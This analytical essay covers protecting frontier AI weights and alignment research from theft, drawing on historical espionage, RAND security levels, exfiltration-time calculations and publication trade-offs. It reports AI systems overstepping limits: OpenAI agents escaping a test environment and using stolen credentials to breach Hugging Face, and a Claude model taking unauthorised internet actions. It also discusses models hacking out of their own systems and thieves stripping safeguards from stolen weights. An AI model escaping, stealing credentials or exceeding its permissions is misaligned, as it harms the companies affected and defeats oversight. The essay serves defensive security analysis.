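Most of the spies in the older cases stole instructions, which someone still had to carry out. Soviet scientists had the American plutonium bomb's design years before they had the plutonium to build it. A thief who steals a model's weights can skip that stage, because anyone with enough suitable computers could run the model soon after receiving the file. Historians' estimates of the time that espionage saved therefore do not apply directly to stolen weights.

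### What a thief would gain

Stealing weights saves roughly the time the thief would have needed to train an equally good model. A developer a year behind the lab would catch up almost at once, but only until the lab released a better model.

Stolen insights and stolen weights are also most useful to different thieves. Algorithmic insights probably help developers near the frontier most, since only a developer that already trains large models can make full use of them. Stolen technology likewise helped East German industries most when they were near the frontier. Weights are most useful to thieves who are far behind, because running a model takes much less skill than training one. A government with no serious AI developer of its own might gain a great deal from a lab's weights but little from its notes.

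The thief would still need computers to run the stolen model. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million would pay for at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. The newest models may cost more to run, and a country that cannot import advanced chips could run fewer copies at once. But a chip shortage would mainly reduce how much work the model could do, rather than hold up its use the way a uranium shortage held up the first Soviet bomb.

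Stolen weights would also help the thief build its next model. A lab can block accounts it suspects of distillation and hide its model's reasoning, but neither precaution works against someone with their own copy. The thief could generate as many training examples as its computers allowed, and could retrain the model to answer questions that the lab had taught it to refuse. The thief would still lack the lab's training data, its record of failed experiments and software like the cluster management system that Linwei Ding copied from Google.

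### How long the file takes to leave

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the weights helps a defender. The time needed to send a file is:

time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

The table assumes that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that a typed page holds 3,000 characters of 8 bits each. It also assumes that the thief sends the file uncompressed and without interruption.

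| Material | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 10,000 typed pages, about what Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project | 30 megabytes | 2.4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| One page describing an algorithmic insight | 3 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | About a fortieth of a second |

A limit on outgoing data can therefore lengthen the theft of weights from a weekend to half a year, but it only delays the theft and does almost nothing to protect insights. Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding's copying, long enough for a thief to send the whole file almost three times at the slower speed. The FBI confronted the GE engineer five months after his talk in Nanjing, by which time a thief at that speed would have had about four-fifths of the file.

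Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression would shorten these times. If a thief could make the file ten times smaller and still have a useful model, 185 days would become less than 19.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would be very effective and hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. Both views are understandable. One megabit a second can carry about 40 typed pages of answers every second, which is enough for a research team. But a lab with hundreds of millions of users would need many such connections, and a thief who controlled 100 of them could again take the file in 44 hours.

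RAND recommends enforcing the limit on network traffic in hardware, because intruders who take over a computer can change its software settings. Even then, somebody inside the data centre could copy the weights onto a pocket-sized drive. Wen Ho Lee took weapons files on portable tapes, which a network limit would not have stopped. A lab also has to keep unauthorised devices away from the machines that hold the weights.

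### Which past failures the measures address

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a lab's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and warns that a strong defence against one does not make up for a weak defence against another. RAND's measures for stopping criminal gangs and insiders, which it calls security level 3 (SL3), would have addressed many of the failures in the older cases.

| Measure | An earlier failure it addresses |
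|---|---|
| Keep few copies, on servers that the lab controls and monitors | Lee moved files from a classified system to an unclassified one, then to tapes |
| Give few people access | A Moscow library lent Adolf Tolkachev documents he had no need for |
| Require several people to approve sensitive actions | Randy Jeffries took home secret papers he was supposed to destroy |
| Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Ding got past Google's monitoring by pasting text into a notes application |
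| Run an insider program, with monitoring and a way to report concerns | FDO probably dismissed Frits Veerman for reporting his suspicions about A. Q. Khan |
| Hold suppliers to the lab's own standard of security | Khan learned Urenco's secrets at a subcontractor |
| Search the premises for hidden devices | Someone hid an audio recorder in an OpenAI conference room |

The restricted software is the most promising of these measures. Researchers can use it to run the model on questions and see the answers, but not to download the weights. Physicists at Los Alamos had to read one another's work, but RAND says most uses of a model's weights do not require unrestricted access to read the whole file. Compartmentalization should therefore hinder a lab's work much less when it applies only to the weights.

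RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should still have direct access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the lab reduced the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. Better software would make the disagreement less important because fewer people would need direct access.

Requiring several approvals fails if colleagues help the thief, as they did at TSMC, or if an approver does not understand the request.

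Keeping few copies may be the hardest measure to apply fully. A lab needs the weights for training, research, internal use and serving customers, and it may let other organisations run the model on their own machines. A thief needs only one poorly protected copy. If the lab rents its data centres, the cloud company's employees may also have physical access to the hardware, so the lab's security depends partly on that company's vetting, much as Urenco's depended on FDO's.

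SL4, which should stop most operations by state agencies, adds confidential computing. This uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine should still not be able to read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with large models. It still needed to be implemented in 2026, when the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among their security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

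The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting past each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in four, and eight would let through one in 256. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. A trusted administrator might be authorised to pass through several of them, as Vladimir Vetrov's job gave him material from all over Directorate T.

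### What the labs have done

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is one of the more detailed public accounts of a lab's recent security work. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which is stricter than limiting the rate of outgoing data because data can go only to approved destinations. Anthropic did not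 say how many accounts still had access, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is close to the low tens.

Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Los Alamos and Google had old records to search, but a theft from an unmonitored cluster might leave no records.

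The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The contractors briefly had something close to what a weight thief wants, which is use of a powerful model without its safeguards, but Anthropic could switch off their access, which it could not do with a stolen copy.

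Outside reviewers think the leading labs are still poorly protected against states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

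In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, since outsiders could easily miss a control that a company does not disclose. But Anthropic's August risk report largely supports the reviewers. Faisal says that Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The safeguards therefore leave out one of the threats for which the historical evidence is strongest, since many of the insiders in the older cases had a foreign intelligence service behind them.

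No theft of a frontier lab's weights by a foreign state has been publicly confirmed, and no reliable report of one seems to have appeared in 2026. But RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a leak that the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Both leaks became known because the files were public. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because a spy service would keep its copy secret and the lab, still having the original, might not notice the theft.

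### Whether the attacker budgets still hold

RAND defined its classes of attacker in 2024, when a serious attack on a well-defended network took skilled people. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. For one of the models, GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost was $168 per run. RAND assumes an amateur has $1,000 to spend and a single professional, in class OC2, has $10,000, which is enough for about 60 such runs.

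The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It also used a simulated company network, not a system built to protect weights. But evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

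The budgets are therefore out of date for attacks over a network. A lab should assume that a few people with a good model can now attempt attacks that required a criminal gang in 2024. The classes still make sense for other kinds of attack, because AI has not lowered the cost of recruiting an employee or entering a guarded building nearly as much. If labs use AI to fix their software faster than attackers can find flaws in it, insiders could become an even larger share of the problem.

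AI models that make hacking cheap also make the first theft of model weights more dangerous. Companies that sell access to these models can refuse to help with an attack or close an attacker's account. But a state that stole the weights of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could remove the model's safeguards and use it against other labs.

A lab also has to consider that its own model may be the thief. Anthropic now plans for the risk that its models will "hack out" of its systems, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems attacking the machines they run on as the fifth most cost-effective priority. Background checks and fear of prison have no obvious equivalent for software. Blocking traffic, restricting interfaces and imposing hardware limits do not depend on the thief's motives, so these measures should work against a model as well as a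 person, unless the model can find a flaw in them.

### The argument over military-grade security

SL5 is the closest a lab could come to military-grade security. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, and a supervisor would accompany everyone who entered the room where they were kept. The lab would buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or make its own, and would protect the weights as strictly as the US government protects top secret information. In 2024 RAND said that no lab could yet do all this, and that doing it would probably require help from national security agencies.

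Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A good economic argument for a requirement is that if a stolen model helps someone attack a bank or a power grid, the lab suffers only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to pay for preventing the theft. A lab that slows down to improve its security may also lose customers to one that does not, but a rule would apply to both.

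Supporters of stricter security also want governments to do what companies cannot. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first, joint public and private investment sixth, and security audits seventh. Some of the paper's authors could profit from the audits, but Neuberger and Rosen also want more government involvement.

The most common objection to security measures is that they slow work down. According to Mehta, Rosen herself accepts that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development. RAND's experts argued most about the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Leo Szilard made a similar complaint about compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project.

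Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how disruptive more modest improvements can be. In the spring of 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Those months of disruption left Anthropic at or below SL3, according to the reviewers. SL5 would require far more, and some of the work could take years.

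It is also uncertain how much the strictest measures would achieve. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Even if such a state would eventually succeed, delaying it would still help, because a model's weights lose much of their value once better models are widely available. The bomb design that Klaus Fuchs passed on in 1945, by contrast, was still useful four years later.

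Strict vetting could drive away talent. A lab that hired only people who could get a security clearance would lose many foreign researchers, and suspicion could push others to leave, as the China Initiative may have done. If these researchers joined a competitor, the lab might lose more than it had protected. This is a strong argument against vetting everyone at a lab, but a much weaker one against vetting the few dozen people who need direct access to the weights.

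Military secrecy would make outside scrutiny harder to preserve. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. A lab working under such secrecy might have kept that result from the public, or never let the testers in. Outside partners also create risks. Anthropic traced three other incidents, in which its models got into real computer systems, to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party.

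Independent testers can do much of their work through the same restricted software that the lab's own staff use, so a lab can protect its weights without shutting testers out. The greater danger is that secrecy spreads, as it did at Carl Zeiss Jena. A lab could use weight security as an excuse to hide its mistakes. A law that required strong protection for weights could guard against this by also guaranteeing independent testers access and the right to publish what they find.

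## What the cases imply for protecting or publishing alignment research

A lab can keep a model's weights secret and still let outsiders test the model. Alignment research is harder to protect this way, because outsiders often need to see the methods and results to use or criticise them.

### What secrecy would require

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how attackers could steal algorithmic insights and what would stop them. Ten of the experts met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the rest contributed remotely. The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of which RAND had already identified as threats to model weights. The six new ones include drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, learning them from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

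The experts' biggest concern was human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people through methods such as bribery, extortion or seduction. They also saw a major risk in employees letting something slip at a conference or social event. Xu Yanjun's invitations to engineers support their concern. But only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research and one in AI safety, while most of the others specialised in security. The group was therefore better qualified to judge the threats than how much the defences would hinder research.

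Compartmentalization is the study's central defence, and a simple calculation helps to explain why. Suppose that n people know an insight and each has the same small chance, p, of leaking it in a given year:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows an insight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent when 1,000 people know it and 5 percent when 50 do. The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which real leaks are not. But a single leak can be enough to lose an insight, so the number of people who know it matters a great deal.

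The study describes five levels of security for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The first level adds little to basic computer security. Each higher level would affect researchers' daily work more.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What researchers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
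| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, no personal devices for research, software that watches for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading states | Strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, reviews of publications |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on protected insights, isolated buildings, possibly living quarters on site |

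The study illustrates level 5 with a fictional researcher who needs a result from another compartment. She can't ask a colleague directly because she doesn't know who works there. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material. Two researchers in the other compartment write a summary without the sensitive details, a security officer reviews it, and the researchers hand it over on a removable drive at an agreed place. This separation makes espionage harder because a foreign service would have to recruit someone in each compartment. But the researcher would presumably have to repeat the procedure for every follow-up question.

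The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and argued about the costs of the highest ones. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the insights were worth the expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a lab should protect and which it should share.

### Why safety research is hard to separate from the rest

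Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core technique in 2017, using it to train simulated robots and to play video games. Five years later, it was helping to turn language models into chatbots that followed instructions. A lab could not have published RLHF as safety research and kept its commercial uses to itself, because both relied on the same training method.

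RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that RLHF can also train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology, because the technique works with whatever values the raters reward. It adds that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to carry them out. It also notes that mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works internally, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer.

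### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

The case for protecting alignment research starts with this overlap, because a rival could use a published safety method to build more capable models. One objection is that skilled researchers elsewhere will find most of the same methods anyway. The RAND commentary largely accepts this, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster. It also warns that safer AI may encourage riskier uses. For example, an army that would not trust an unreliable system with weapons might trust a somewhat more reliable one too much.

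If a developer can see a test's questions in advance, it can train a model to pass, and even a careful developer may accidentally include published questions in its training data. A good score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The Y-12 guards' excellent ratings in mock attacks were misleading for the same reason.

On the other hand, a safety method protects only the systems whose developers use it. If one lab finds a reliable way to stop its AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers and keeps it secret, its rivals' agents will remain as dangerous as before. Rivals may rediscover the method within a few months. Slowing a rival's progress for that long may be an advantage, but if the rival runs unsafe systems in the meantime, they could harm everyone, including the lab that kept the secret.

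Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. In 1997 the US standards agency invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard and to attack one another's proposals. It chose a Belgian design, which became one of the most widely used ciphers. A good cipher stays secure when its design is public because only the key has to be secret. Some alignment research is similar, since a lab can explain how a test works without releasing the questions. But a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards can't be published this way, because the prompts themselves are what has to stay secret.

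Older rules give labs little help in deciding what to publish. NSDD-189, the 1985 American directive on open science, covers research that scientists ordinarily publish, whereas a lab has to decide whether to publish at all. The Smyth Report of 1945 outlined the bomb project and withheld many details, yet the outline still helped Soviet engineers. A lab that announces which safety method worked, but not how, may likewise save a rival from trying several methods that fail.

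### Oak Ridge and the cost of not explaining

Secrecy can make dangerous work more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman describes in *Los Alamos From Below* how this happened at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. Oak Ridge had produced only tiny amounts of uranium-235, and its staff were practising the chemistry they would need for larger amounts. They kept getting their measurements wrong, so Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting despite the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and learned, when he asked, that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

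The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and was confident that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium atoms. In water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. When Feynman followed Segrè to Oak Ridge, he found further dangers, such as boxes of material stored on both sides of the same wall.

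The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow rules they didn't understand. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the process worked. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The staff then formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

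Feynman also describes the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. They completed three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they completed nine in three months, which is nine times the rate. Knowing the purpose of the work probably explains only part of the increase. Feynman had just replaced a manager who, he says, was neglecting the work, and the team had learned to run several problems at once. His account may also be exaggerated, since he gave it many years later and enjoyed telling a good story.

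The Oak Ridge case supports telling more of the people who do the work, which is a much smaller disclosure than publishing. The secrecy there also did nothing to stop Klaus Fuchs, because what Feynman explained to the plant's staff was elementary at Los Alamos, where Fuchs had access to it. A frontier lab could make a similar mistake if it hid the reasons for its safeguards from its own engineers. For example, an engineer who didn't know that a monitor relied on a model's written reasoning might remove the reasoning to save money.

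### Sharing safety technology with a rival

During the Cold War, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These safety locks prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. According to the RAND commentary, Washington shared the technology to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, and earlier contact between experts on the two sides helped make this possible.

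The United States also had reasons to help China and Pakistan, but it lacked the same history of contact with them, which made cooperation harder. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

These cases are too few to show that earlier contact made the difference. Locks are also unusually easy to share because they don't make a bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF improves the product. The Soviet case is therefore a good precedent for sharing methods that restrain a model without improving it, but not for sharing alignment research in general.

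Contact between experts takes years to build and can end quickly. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began an exchange in 1994 on subjects such as the safe storage of nuclear materials. It ended in 1999, the year the Cox report accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, according to NTI, an American nuclear-risk nonprofit. Even so, in July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries together at the centre.

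The RAND commentary proposes starting AI cooperation with less technical subjects, such as how to report accidents. China had more practice with this in early 2025, when all three of its AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. Discussing such rules is unlikely to reveal a valuable technique. It also won't give the other side a method for making a model safe, so it can build trust but can't replace sharing research.

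### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation.

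OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was no more specific.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied the accusation in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

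Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share information for the sake of safety and still break a rule, and removing the details that seem sensitive doesn't give them permission to share the rest. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed or which policies they broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether those policies were as clear as it claims. People whose job is to talk to outside reviewers need to know in advance what they may say.

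The letter also said that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three have an obvious interest in saying so, but former employees had made similar complaints before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

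Fear of speaking up is a problem for security as well as safety. Labs depend on employees to report suspicious colleagues, and the Dutch laboratory FDO probably dismissed Frits Veerman for doing so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 up, before most of the expensive measures. If a lab punishes staff for a misjudged conversation with a reviewer, they may be less willing to report real spies.

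### What to publish, share or hold back

A lab could sort its alignment research by asking whether each piece stays useful after an adversary has seen it, and whether it can do much good if other developers don't have it. The lab also has to estimate how much the work would help a rival build more capable models.

| Decision | What belongs here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Methods that still work when everyone knows them and help most if others adopt them | A procedure for shutting down AI agents that leave their test environment, including the cases where it failed |
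| Share under agreement | Evidence that reviewers or other labs need but attackers could misuse | Detailed records of an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in |
| Hold back | Work that loses its value once known, or that mainly speeds up development | Unused questions from a test of dangerous abilities |

Many projects have parts that belong in different rows. For example, a lab with a new test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could publish the method and the scores, give government testers the tasks under an agreement, and keep a fresh set of tasks that no developer has seen. The agreement should state in writing what staff may discuss with the testers and who can approve exceptions, and it should protect staff who keep to it. The people who approve publications should not also be responsible for the company's image.

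A lab should set a review date for anything it holds back, because techniques become outdated and rivals discover them independently. A method that hundreds of engineers use will probably leak soon, so strict secrecy makes more sense for work that only a few people need.

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes put a technique in the wrong row, because the choice depends on guessing how people will use it later. In 2017, RLHF would have looked like a safety method with little commercial value, and a reviewer would probably have recommended publishing it without much debate.
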